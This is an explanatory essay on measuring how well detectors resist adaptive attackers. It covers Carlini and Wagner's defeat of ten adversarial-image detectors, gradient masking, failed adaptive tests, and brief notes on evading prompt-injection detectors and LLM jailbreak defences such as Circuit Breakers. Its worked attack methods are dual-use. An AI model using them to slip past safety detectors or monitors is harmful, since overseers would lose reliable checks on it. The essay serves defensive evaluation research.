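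Tsipras and colleagues proved that no clever combination of clues escapes the problem. In this task, with a strong clue that is right 95% of the time:

*accuracy under attack ≤ 19 × (1 − ordinary accuracy)*

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong clue achieves the result in the last row. A developer who chose by test score would reject it for one that almost always fails under attack. Prompt filters could have a similar problem. Typical attack phrases are weak clues that an attacker can change freely, but the attacker may find it harder to disguise what an instruction would make the model do.

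The task is artificial, but image models show some of the same conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that smaller changes to an image were enough to make the more accurate models misclassify it. On one of its fitted curves, going from 70% to 80% accuracy roughly halves the change that an attacker needs. The conflict also appears in more recent models. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust ImageNet models had an ordinary accuracy of 50% to 84%, against about 94% for the reference model. Robust models were still substantially less accurate when compared with ordinary models of the same architecture.

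None of this contradicts Ford and colleagues, because the two groups measured accuracy on different images. Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean images and raise it on noisy ones, but it doesn't help with every kind of damage. On images with severely altered contrast, Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained model was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. Whether the more accurate model is also the more robust one can therefore depend on which images the developer tests on.

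High accuracy can still be a good starting point for robustness. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives a method for doing this, but the guarantee applies to the resulting classifier, not the original.

### Future attacks resemble the test attacks

The best evidence for this step comes from real misuse of AI models. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, draws on prompt logs that malicious users left behind. Most of their attempts to get around a model's safeguards were simple. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate techniques, even though some of these users were highly skilled.

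A fixed collection of simple attempts would represent such users fairly well, and a detector that did better on it would probably stop more of them. That is most of what matters to an operator whose losses add up from many small abuses, but an operator worried about a single catastrophic success, such as help with a biological weapon, has to care about the rare attacker who tries harder.

The logs give an incomplete picture of attackers, since they come only from people careless enough to leave them. These people also had little reason to try anything harder, because the safeguards gave little protection and simple attempts mostly worked. When one model refused, its user switched to another model without safeguards, which completed the task. The attacks were simple partly because the defences were weak, so a detector that reliably blocked them would change what attackers do next.

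Even an unsophisticated attack can get past a detector if it differs from the attacks the detector was built on. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a prompt-injection detector that had an F1 of 1.000 on its own synthetic benchmark and 0.000 on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained injections. This result comes from one detector and a small sample.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, made a much more careful comparison, using four detectors of attacks on computer networks. Two combine many decision trees (random forest and XGBoost) and two are neural networks. Zaro first measured how many known attacks each detector caught, then altered those attacks to evade it. The alterations affected only features that an attacker controls, such as packet sizes and timing, and at most roughly doubled a typical feature's value. In a separate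 test, Zaro left each of six attack families out of the training data in turn, retrained the detectors and measured how much of the missing family they caught. All detection thresholds allowed about 1% false positives.

| Detector | Known attacks caught | Altered attacks caught, worst case | Unseen families caught, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
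| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The scores on known attacks are useless for choosing between these detectors, because all four lie within a tenth of a percentage point. The scores for robustness to altered attacks are slightly more useful, since they correctly place the two tree-based detectors above the neural networks. But random forest and XGBoost have equal robustness scores, even though random forest catches nearly twice as much of the unseen material. The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.60, and with only four detectors, chance would produce one at least that high about a fifth of the time.

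The tree-based detectors are robust to small changes in known attacks, but they still miss many new ones. To check whether they only looked robust because the test attacks were too weak, Zaro used an exact method that covers every permitted alteration, and proved that at least 99.8% of the sampled attacks would still be caught. On a second dataset, the three detectors that Zaro retested caught 96% to 99.8% of altered attacks but only 28.5% to 83.3% of attacks from unseen families.

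These findings were unplanned. Zaro originally meant to use altered attacks as a substitute for unseen ones, and to use the missing families as a quick check that the substitute was sound.

### The more accurate detector is also the more robust one

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, tested the argument's conclusion more directly. They built 37 versions of one malware-detection system and set each to a false positive rate of about 1%. Every version has three stages. The first looks for signatures, byte patterns from known malware. The second uses the file's contents to estimate how likely it is to be malicious. The third, which takes about eight seconds, runs the file in an emulator and classifies it by its behaviour.

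To measure robustness, the researchers altered 700 pieces of malware without breaking them. They did this for attackers with four levels of knowledge, from none to full knowledge of the first two stages. They counted an attack as successful if any alteration available at the attacker's level got past the whole system.

The standard version, which runs each file through three stages and stops early if one flags it as malware, was the most accurate overall and also the most robust against almost every type of attacker.

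Among the faster versions, a higher detection rate no longer meant greater robustness. These versions save time by letting the second stage clear files whose estimated probability of being malware falls below a threshold set by the developer. Raising the threshold increased the detection rate, because the second stage decided more cases and is more accurate than the third, but robustness peaked at a middle setting. One of the fastest versions, with a threshold of 3.7%, still caught about 96% of ordinary malware. It was weak under attack because an attacker who fooled the second stage had beaten the whole system. Its third stage, which had far less training data than in the standard version, stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two.

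The attacker's knowledge also mattered. In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know the signatures and about 25% when the attacker did. A test on ordinary malware can't measure that difference. Even the robustness figures are probably too high, because Ponte and colleagues designed their attacks against the early stages or a substitute before running them on the full system.

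Research on poisoned training data, in which an attacker plants false labels, supports the same conclusion. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) compares methods for finding the planted labels. In two of four comparisons, the attacker's success rate was more than twice as high against the method that scored better on the usual metric. The ranking reversed once the attacker knew which method the defender used.

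Munirathinam goes further and asserts that a detector with a 10% better benchmark score is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. He offers no measurement for this, and the top of Ponte and colleagues' ranking suggests that it is too sweeping. The most accurate detector is sometimes also the most robust, but a developer can't tell when from the accuracy figures alone.

### What a fixed test can rule out

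A fixed test does support one firm inference, and it is a negative one. If a test attack passes the detector and achieves its goal, and the threat model allows that attack, then the defence has failed on that goal. If no test attack works, an attack outside the test still might. In terms of the earlier definition of robustness:

*robustness ≤ 1 − share of goals that the test attacks achieved*

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the loss the attack finds and the worst loss the threat model permits. The error in an ordinary accuracy test can go in either direction and shrinks with a larger sample, but a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and testing more inputs doesn't correct this.

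The error can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two defences. Uesato and colleagues re-tested two defences for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Under the attacks from the original papers, PixelDefend, which cleans up each image before classification, kept 75% accuracy, and adversarial training kept 47%. Under stronger attacks, PixelDefend's accuracy fell below 10%, while adversarial training showed no measurable drop.

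A bad detection result also needs careful interpretation, because an attack that evades the detector may still fail. Some useful tests don't contain attacks at all. Ford and colleagues tested a group of image defences on random noise after other researchers had already broken them, and none did better than an undefended model. This check takes little effort and would have raised doubts before the defences were published. However, one adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits became more robust to small changes without coping any better with noise, so failing the noise check is a reason to doubt a defence but doesn't prove that it fails.

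A fixed test gives a developer comparing two detectors only an upper limit on the robustness of each. Suppose the test includes several attacks for each of 100 harmful goals, and the attacks succeed on 20 goals against detector A and 5 against detector B. A's robustness is then at most 80% on those goals, and B's is at most 95%. The true figures could be 70% and 10%. If the developer needs a detector that resists at least 90% of the goals, the fixed test is enough to reject A, but someone would have to attack B adaptively to find out whether it is any better.

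## What an adaptive attack is, shown on ten image detectors

A precise definition of an adaptive attack comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. It has three conditions:

- The attacker designs it after the developer has completely specified the defence.
- The attacker makes use of knowledge about the defence.
- Only the threat model limits what the attacker may do.

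Under the first condition, the attacker acts after the defence is final. If a developer then changes the defence, someone has to design a new attack, because the old one is no longer an adaptive test of the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack of an evaluation to the final run of a model on its test data.

Under the third condition, the attacker may use any method, including ones the developer never considered, but must stay within the stated limits. If a developer says that a defence resists changes up to a certain total size, then according to Carlini and colleagues, an attack that uses a different measure of size doesn't break that defence, although it may show that the defence is of limited practical use.

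### Kerckhoffs's principle

The second condition relies on Kerckhoffs's principle, which began as a rule for military ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it. Only the key has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

The main reason is that a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. An army can choose a new key the same day, but if it relies on a secret design that leaks, it has to invent, build and distribute a new cipher. Similarly, changing how a detector works takes far longer than changing a password. Anyone can also download some detectors, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2.

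Carlini and colleagues accept a machine learning defence that keeps its random numbers secret, as long as it draws fresh ones for every input and still works when the attacker knows how it draws them. They reject adding the same secret random numbers to every output, because an attacker can recover the numbers by subtracting what the model should have produced from the output.

It is less clear whether a detector's trained weights can serve as a key. A developer can replace them by retraining, which takes some effort. But an attacker may not need the weights if attacks that beat a similar detector also beat this one.

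### Strong, new and expensive attacks

An attack run unchanged is not adaptive, even if it is the strongest in the literature. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers developed and tuned every existing attack against existing defences, so there is a good chance that any one of them will work badly against a new defence. If the attack fails, the defence may be strong, or the attack may need adjusting.

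Whether an attack is adaptive doesn't depend on whether its method is new. One of the defences that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 blurs each image before classifying it, by replacing every pixel with the average of the 3×3 block around it. They first ran their attack on the classifier without the blur. When they added the blur, 80% of the altered images no longer fooled the classifier. They then treated the blur as the first layer of the network, since image networks already average neighbouring pixels, and ran the same attack on the whole system. On average, the attack now needed to change the image no more than it did against an undefended classifier.

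Extra computing power lets an attack search for longer, but it doesn't direct the search towards inputs that evade the detector. A search can also be too short, so Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves. Hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Athalye and colleagues give a defence no credit for slowing an attack from one second to ten. Their argument is convincing for seconds of computing time, but less so for a defence that adds weeks of skilled work for an attacker.

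### Ten detectors and a stronger attack

By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner collected ten of these detectors from seven papers, all at most about a year old. Seven of the detectors had no released code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those themselves.

They used two standard image collections. MNIST has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. Without a defence, their classifiers labelled 99.4% of the digits and 91.5% of the photographs correctly.

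Several of the developers had tested their detectors on two older attacks. The fast gradient sign method works out, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the classifier's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in a single step. The other attack, JSMA, changes a few pixels, one at a time. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack of their own, which takes many steps and looks for the smallest change that works. It adjusts the image to make this quantity as small as possible:

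*‖x′ − x‖² + c × ℓ(x′)*

Here *x* is the original image and *x′* the altered one. The first term measures how much the image has changed. The second measures how far the attack still is from success:

*ℓ(x′) = max( highest score of any other label − score of the target label, −κ )*

The target label is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and the scores are the numbers the classifier gives each label before it turns them into probabilities. With κ set to 0, ℓ is how far the target's score is below the highest score, and it reaches 0 when the target's score becomes the highest. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's score is well above the others, so the classifier gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

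The number *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The attack tries a range of values because it barely changes the image when *c* is too small, so the label stays correct, and changes the image more than necessary when *c* is too large.

With no limit on the size of the change, such an attack should almost always succeed. Carlini and Wagner therefore measured robustness by the average distortion the attack needed, where distortion is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The undefended digit classifier had an average of 2.05. They tested the detectors against attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge. A useful detector should have forced the better-informed attackers to distort the images much more.

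### Two detectors trained on attacks

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, hoped that detection could end the arms race between attackers and defenders. They argued that a classifier works well on data like its training data, so images that fool it must come from a different distribution. A good enough statistical method should then detect the difference. For handwritten digits, they trained a classifier with eleven labels, one for each digit and one for attacks. It caught over 99.7% of the digits altered with the fast gradient sign method and about 84% of those altered with JSMA.

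Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to tell altered images from unaltered ones. This detector was over 99% accurate on three image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both groups also reported that their detectors withstood attackers who adapted to them, but these attackers used only simple, existing methods.

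Both papers contain signs of trouble. Gong and colleagues trained a detector on photographs altered with the fast gradient sign method at a strength of 0.03, then varied the strength:

| Strength of the test attack | Altered photographs caught |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.03 (as in training) | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% |

The detector missed nearly all alterations made at a third of the strength used in its training. Some of these fainter alterations probably didn't fool the classifier, so not every miss would have done harm.

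Grosse and colleagues found a similar gap between attack methods. When they trained their eleven-label classifier only on the fast gradient sign method, it caught 9.6% of the digits altered with JSMA. When they trained it on JSMA instead, it caught 77% to 99.6% of fast gradient sign attacks, depending on the strength of the attack.

Carlini and Wagner gave both detectors a better chance by training them on digits altered with the stronger attack. They then used that attack to make new adversarial examples against the undefended classifier, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. The eleven-label classifier caught 98.5% of them, and the separate detector caught 98%.

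Detection was much harder on photographs, where the two detectors mentioned earlier reached 70% detection only at a false positive rate of 40%. Gong and colleagues had reported over 99% accuracy on the same collection against the weaker one-step attack.

### Joining the classifier and the detector

The eleven-label classifier was easy to attack directly because the detector was already part of it. The attacker had only one more label to avoid, "attack". Carlini and Wagner's attack on the whole network succeeded every time, with an average distortion of 2.26, about 10% more than without a defence.

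Against the separate detector, the attacker has to fool two networks with one image. An image that fools the classifier may set off the detector, and the changes that calm the detector may restore the correct label. Carlini and Wagner solved this by combining the two networks into a single function, *G*, with eleven scores. The first ten are the classifier's own scores for the ten digits. The eleventh, for "attack", is:

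*G₁₁(x) = (D(x) + 1) × top(x)*

*D(x)* is the detector's score, which is positive if the detector flags the image and negative if it lets the image pass. *top(x)* is the highest of the classifier's ten scores.

To see why this works, subtract *top(x)* from both sides:

*G₁₁(x) − top(x) = D(x) × top(x)*

If *top(x)* is positive, the right-hand side has the same sign as *D(x)*. When the detector flags an image, the eleventh score is therefore the highest, and the combined model outputs "attack". Otherwise, the eleventh score is below *top(x)*, and the model outputs the classifier's usual answer. A negative *top(x)* would reverse these results.

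The attacker can now run the ordinary attack on *G* as if it were a single classifier. Suppose the aim is to make a 3 pass for an 8. With invented numbers, and κ set to 0, the search might go like this:

| | Score for "3" | Score for "8" | Detector's score *D* | Score for "attack" | How far "8" is behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 10 | 2 | −0.8 | 2 | 8 |
| Partway through | 6 | 7 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
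| End | 5 | 8 | −0.1 | 7.2 | Ahead by 0.8 |

At the start, "3" has the highest score, so the search changes pixels to lower that score and raise the score for "8". Partway through, the classifier already labels the image "8", but the detector flags it and "attack" now has the highest score. The search then has to lower the detector's score while keeping "8" above "3". At the end, "8" has the highest of all eleven scores, so the image fools the classifier and passes the detector.

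The attacker uses ordinary gradient descent. At each step, they calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the scores, then adjust the pixels in the direction that helps the attack. An attacker who has the weights can calculate this as easily for the detector as for the classifier, because both are neural networks. The detector therefore adds a condition to the search but doesn't prevent it.

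The exact form of *G* still matters because the attack would rarely find a good image if the eleventh score varied by several orders of magnitude during the search. No single value of *c* could then balance that score against the size of the change. Multiplying by the classifier's top score keeps the eleventh score on a similar scale to the others.

With this function, Carlini and Wagner's attack beat the separate detector every time. The average distortion was 2.31, about 13% more than without a defence. On photographs, attacking the two detectors increased the distortion by less than 5%.

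The same detector can therefore catch 98% of attacks in one test and none in the next. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) explains that this also happens with detectors for language models because AUROC measures how well a detector ranks a fixed set of inputs, while an attacker changes individual inputs until their scores fall below one threshold.

### The other eight detectors

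The rest of the ten used a wide range of methods:

| What the defence does | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the classifier's inner layers with a second network | Photographs: 81% caught, with 28% false positives | Distortion up 34%, still invisible |
| Looks for patterns that natural images hardly contain | Digits: works. Photographs: nothing to detect | Attacker avoids those patterns |
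| Lets the classifier see only an image's main components | n/a | Easier to attack than an ordinary undefended network |
| Checks statistics of the inner layers in several stages | First stage, digits: 62% caught, with 37% false positives | n/a |
| Tests whether a whole batch of images is unusual | Missed batches of 100 digits and 10,000 photographs | n/a |
| Compares an image's inner representation with those of training images | Digits: works. Photographs: fails | Digits: distortion rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
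| Randomly switches off parts of the classifier and checks whether its answers vary | 75% of digits and 95% of photographs caught | Digits: distortion rises to 3.68. Photographs: about five times as much |
| Blurs the image | Stops 80% of low-confidence attacks on digits | No more distortion needed |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that five of the ten detectors gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two were effective only on simple images. Six were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about them.

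The count slightly understates how well one detector did, the one that randomly switches off parts of the classifier. Fooling it on photographs took about five times the usual distortion, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. But an undefended classifier can be fooled on photographs with so little distortion that even five times as much was invisible. The first direct attack on this detector, which used a function like *G*, still left 60% of the altered images detected. Carlini and Wagner then looked for images that would fool many random versions of the classifier at once, and succeeded 98% of the time.

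Some later defences have resisted adaptive attacks better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against adversarial patches, which are patterns that stop a vision system from recognising an object. Adaptive attacks easily got past one defence, SAC, but had little effect on another, PAD.

### What the detectors had learned

The detectors had mostly learned to recognise the marks that particular attacks leave. The clearest case is the detector that looks for patterns rare in natural images. It worked well on MNIST digits, and Carlini and Wagner found that it was detecting changes to the image border. The border pixels are almost always exactly black, because the dataset's creators centred each digit in a larger frame, and ordinary attacks change them slightly. An attacker might avoid detection just by leaving the border alone. On photographs, which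 have no such border, the detector found no difference between altered and unaltered images.

The detector that compares inner representations scores each image by how closely it resembles the training images with the same label. It failed on photographs, where the adversarial version scored higher than the original in 80% of cases.

These results also weaken the statistical argument for detection. Grosse and colleagues could reliably detect the older attacks from batches of only 50 to 100 altered digits, but the same kind of test missed the stronger attack in a batch of 10,000 photographs. Even if adversarial examples as a whole must differ from natural images, a defender still has to find the difference, and attackers can choose examples in which it is small. Grosse and colleagues later acknowledged in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach, but added that these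 attacks require more computation.

Training on more kinds of attack helps to some extent. Gong and colleagues trained a detector on both of the older attacks, and it was over 99% accurate on each. But the digit experiments show that this doesn't solve the problem. Carlini and Wagner had trained both detectors on the strong attack, so the detectors caught nearly all new images from it when the attacker aimed only at the classifier. When the attacker aimed the same algorithm at the detector too, it produced images that neither detector caught.

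Some developers now run this test themselves. The final evaluation in *GraphRectify* (2026), which presents a new detector of altered images, uses attacks that try to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

### Attackers who do not have the detector

Real attackers rarely have a detector's weights, since a company can keep them on its own servers. A developer could therefore object that the perfect-knowledge results describe an unrealistic attacker.

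Carlini and Wagner tested this objection with their limited-knowledge attacker. For the eleven-label classifier, they split the training images in half and trained a protected classifier on each half. One classifier was the target. The attacker had full access only to the other, called the substitute, and built attacks against it. Attacks built against one model often work on another, even when the two have different designs and training data. This is called transfer. To make transfer more likely, the attacker uses a larger κ, so that the substitute gives the wrong answer with high confidence and the image may still fool a target that differs slightly.

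The attacks built on the substitute succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as in a matching test without the detector. The average distortions were:

| | No detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has the target's weights | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Attacker has only a substitute | 5.1 | 5.3 |

Keeping the weights secret more than doubled the distortion the attacker needed, with or without the detector. The detector itself added only 4%. Carlini and Wagner report the same result for the separate detector.

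Secrecy may still have some value. They note that people begin to see changes to a digit at a distortion of about 3.8, so many of the images made with a substitute would probably look odd to a person. That would matter only if a person looked at the images.

Lack of access hindered the attacker less against some of the other detectors. Against the detector that compares inner representations, an attacker with a separate 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge. Against the detector that randomly switches off parts of the classifier, 90% of the full-knowledge attacks on digits also worked on a second model, and increasing the distortion by 15% raised this to 98%.

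Grosse and colleagues had also run substitute tests and reached the opposite conclusion. On digits, their detector caught 97% of the JSMA attacks built on an ordinary substitute and all but the faintest fast gradient sign attacks. This is probably because they used the older attacks, which don't search for high-confidence errors. A test in which the attacker has limited knowledge therefore needs a strong attack as much as any other test does.

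Transfer attacks also work against more recent detectors. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) studies detectors that pass an image through an image-encoding model and measure how well the model reproduces it. Attacks on them worked whether or not the attacker used one of the defender's own encoding models, although each experiment used relatively few images.

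Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered images using only public models and fooled six commercial AI systems, with success rates of 22% to 100%. They cite earlier findings that images altered to make a model misperceive a scene transfer consistently between models, while image-based jailbreaks and prompt injections transfer unreliably.

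## Why a test that is called adaptive can still be too weak

After the failures of 2017, more developers began to attack their own defences before publishing them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defences had an adaptive test in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. The same group then chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all with adaptive tests, and circumvented every one.

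An attack can fail because the defence is robust or because the attack is weak, and developers who have put a lot of work into a defence are tempted to assume that it is robust.

### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's error would grow if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes these numbers useless for finding images that fool the classifier, even though such images still exist.

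Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an undefended classifier whose final scores are rounded to, say, three decimal places. The labels rarely change, so nearly every adversarial example still works. But as a pixel changes slightly, the rounded score stays constant and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient-based attack makes no progress. An attacker can instead make larger changes and compare the scores, or delete the rounding step from their own copy and attack the rest. One of the thirteen defences had a similar flaw by accident. Its last step took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm, which does nothing in exact arithmetic but made the gradient unstable in practice. Removing that step was enough to break the defence.

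In 2018, Athalye and colleagues looked for gradient masking in nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. They found three causes and a way around each:

- **A step without a usable gradient, such as rounding.** The attacker runs the defence as usual but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when calculating the gradient. If the step only cleans up the image, its output is nearly the same as its input, so the attacker can calculate as if the step did nothing.
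- **Randomness.** If the defence randomly changes the image or the network, the gradient from a single run is misleading. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- **Long chains of computation.** Some defences run a network repeatedly and feed each output back in, which can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the calculation avoids the loop.

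With these methods, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of six defences to between 0% and 9%. For three of the six, the figures are for the defence without the adversarial training its developers had suggested adding. The seventh defence kept 55% accuracy because imperfections in how it worked in practice hindered the attack, although its underlying idea gave no protection. The two defences that didn't mask their gradients both used adversarial training and kept 47% and 15%.

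Gradient masking is often visible in a developer's own results, because it can make weaker attacks beat stronger ones. An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step, and an attacker with access to the model should beat one without it. Random guessing shouldn't find errors that a gradient attack misses. Attacks should succeed more often when they are allowed to change the input more, and they should always succeed when the change is unlimited.

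One of the thirteen defences failed this last check. Its developers tested it on handwritten digits with changes of up to half the brightness range. At that limit, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier could tell them apart. The developers' attacks still didn't reduce accuracy to zero, a sign that the attacks were too weak.

Weak adaptive tests remain a problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness research, describes defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that removes noise in many steps. Earlier evaluations of these defences used approximate gradients and too few random draws. When researchers calculated the gradients correctly and used enough draws, the defences proved far less robust than they had appeared.

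### Four faults in the thirteen adaptive tests

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had used. In most cases, the attacks reduced a defence's accuracy to that of a baseline model under attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences for variety, before knowing which would fail, and reported on every one they chose. All but one of the development teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

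The first common fault is to attack only part of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues list this lesson for seven of the thirteen defences. In 2020, Yang and colleagues published a detector with a reported accuracy of 99% under attack, but the attack targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. When Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) attacked both together in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, the accuracy fell below 12%. Attacking one part can still be the right choice if the whole defence depends on it. Complicated defences often have only one or two components that matter, and an attack on those can be both simpler and stronger.

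Developers also reuse an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how it must change for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that published attacks encourage this, because the papers usually describe only the final, successful version, not how it was developed. The necessary changes can be small. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a language-model defence called Circuit Breakers failed every time after three modifications to the attack used in its original evaluation.

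A subtler fault lies in the loss function, the quantity that the attack tries to make as large or as small as possible. If the best value of that quantity doesn't correspond to a successful attack, even a perfect search will fail. Suppose that an attack looks for the image with the highest value of

*(lead of the wrong label) − (detector's score)*

and that the detector flags any image with a score above 1. With invented numbers, one image has a lead of 10 and a detector score of 3, for a total of 7. Another has a lead of 2 and a detector score of 0.2, for a total of 1.8. The search will return the first image, which the detector flags, although the second would have succeeded. More computing time can't fix this. Carlini and Wagner's combined function from 2017 avoids the problem, because the target label gets the highest score only when the attack succeeds.

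The fourth fault is stopping the attack too early. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the scores change abruptly. The developers designed it this way to deprive attackers of a gradient. They tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training.

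Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps, but the error fluctuated so much that the attack found adversarial examples mostly by luck. They then averaged the slope over 20,000 random variations of the image at each of 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The network would have been more robust with adversarial training alone. Adversarial training works only if the attacks used in training are strong, and a defence that keeps those attacks from finding errors also keeps the network from learning to correct them.

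### A detector that went from 71.4% to 0%

*The Odds are Odd*, which Roth and colleagues published in 2019, presents a detector based on random noise. The idea is that noise should barely affect a classifier's scores for an ordinary photograph but should disturb its scores for an altered one. The detector takes the lead of the predicted label over each other label and measures how much that lead shrinks when it adds noise:

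*drop = lead on the image − average lead on noisy copies*

The detector rejects the image if the drop for any other label exceeds a threshold. The developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

They had also tried an adaptive attack. Because the detector uses random noise, they took an existing attack that maximises the classifier's error and averaged it over many noisy copies, the usual remedy for randomness. It succeeded more often than the ordinary attacks, but its success rate was still low.

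Tramèr and colleagues worked out why. An attack that maximises the error produces an enormous lead for the wrong label, and even a robust lead of that size shrinks by an unusual amount. An attack that makes the smallest possible change has the opposite problem, because it barely gets the wrong label ahead and a little noise reverses the result. These invented numbers, with a threshold of 3, show the pattern:

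| Image | Lead | Average lead in noise | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 8 | 7 | 1 | Passes |
| Attack that maximises the error | 30 | 12 | 18 | Flagged |
| The same attack, averaged over noise | 30 | 24 | 6 | Flagged |
| Attack that makes the smallest change | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 | Flagged |
| Attack that copies an ordinary photograph's scores | 8 | 6 | 2 | Passes |

In the last row's attack, the attacker instead picks an ordinary photograph of something else, such as a truck, and alters an image of, for example, a dog until the classifier gives the two nearly the same scores. The altered image's lead is then about the same size as a real truck's.

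This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. The developers also had a version that used ten kinds of noise and needed more computation. It caught just 10%, because ten checks create more chances for a false alarm and the developers had to loosen the thresholds to compensate. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the new attack over noise as well, the detector caught none of the images and was more likely to reject an unaltered photograph than an altered one.

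The averaging method was therefore sound, but the developers applied it to the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues note that copying another image's scores is much harder against an adversarially trained classifier, so the same detector might do better when paired with one.

### The 2019 guidelines and the worst case per image

Carlini and colleagues turned the known mistakes into a checklist in 2019. Besides checks for gradient masking, they recommend including an attack that doesn't use gradients and one that starts from a similar substitute model. They also recommend trying any new attack on defences that others have already broken, to make sure it works. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations.

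The guidelines come with a warning that their items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences, including a leading form of adversarial training, don't satisfy them all. Some checks also work poorly on certain kinds of defence. Gradient-free attacks, for example, are good at revealing gradient masking, but the ones available in 2019 did badly against randomised defences.

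One item on the list changes how developers should calculate the result. Suppose that a developer runs two attacks on ten images. Attack A fools the classifier on images 1 to 4, and attack B on images 5 to 8. Each attack leaves an accuracy of 60%, so a developer who reports the stronger attack will report 60%. But a real attacker can use A on some images and B on others, which leaves only images 9 and 10. The accuracy under attack is 20%:

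*accuracy under attack = share of images that survive every attack*

This matches the definition of robustness as a worst case for each goal. Combining attacks helps only if they fail on different images, so adding near-copies of the same attack helps very little. AutoAttack, a widely used tool from 2020, combines four different attacks, but it runs the same four against every defence.

### Planting a weakness to test the attack

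Zimmermann and colleagues check the attack before trusting its result. They build a version of the defence that certainly has an error and see whether the attack finds it. For each image, the test works like this:

1. Create many slightly altered copies of the image, and at least one copy altered by the full amount that the threat model allows.
2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one, trained to give one label to the slightly altered copies and another to the fully altered ones.
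3. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the unaltered image.

Every fully altered copy is now a valid adversarial example, so a good attack should almost always succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues require success on at least 95% of images. They also run a random search for comparison, because a test that random search can pass reveals little about the attack.

An attack on a detector has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example must get past the detector. But the detector was built for another task and may reject very little in the new one, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. In the inverted version, the attack must therefore find an example that the detector does flag.

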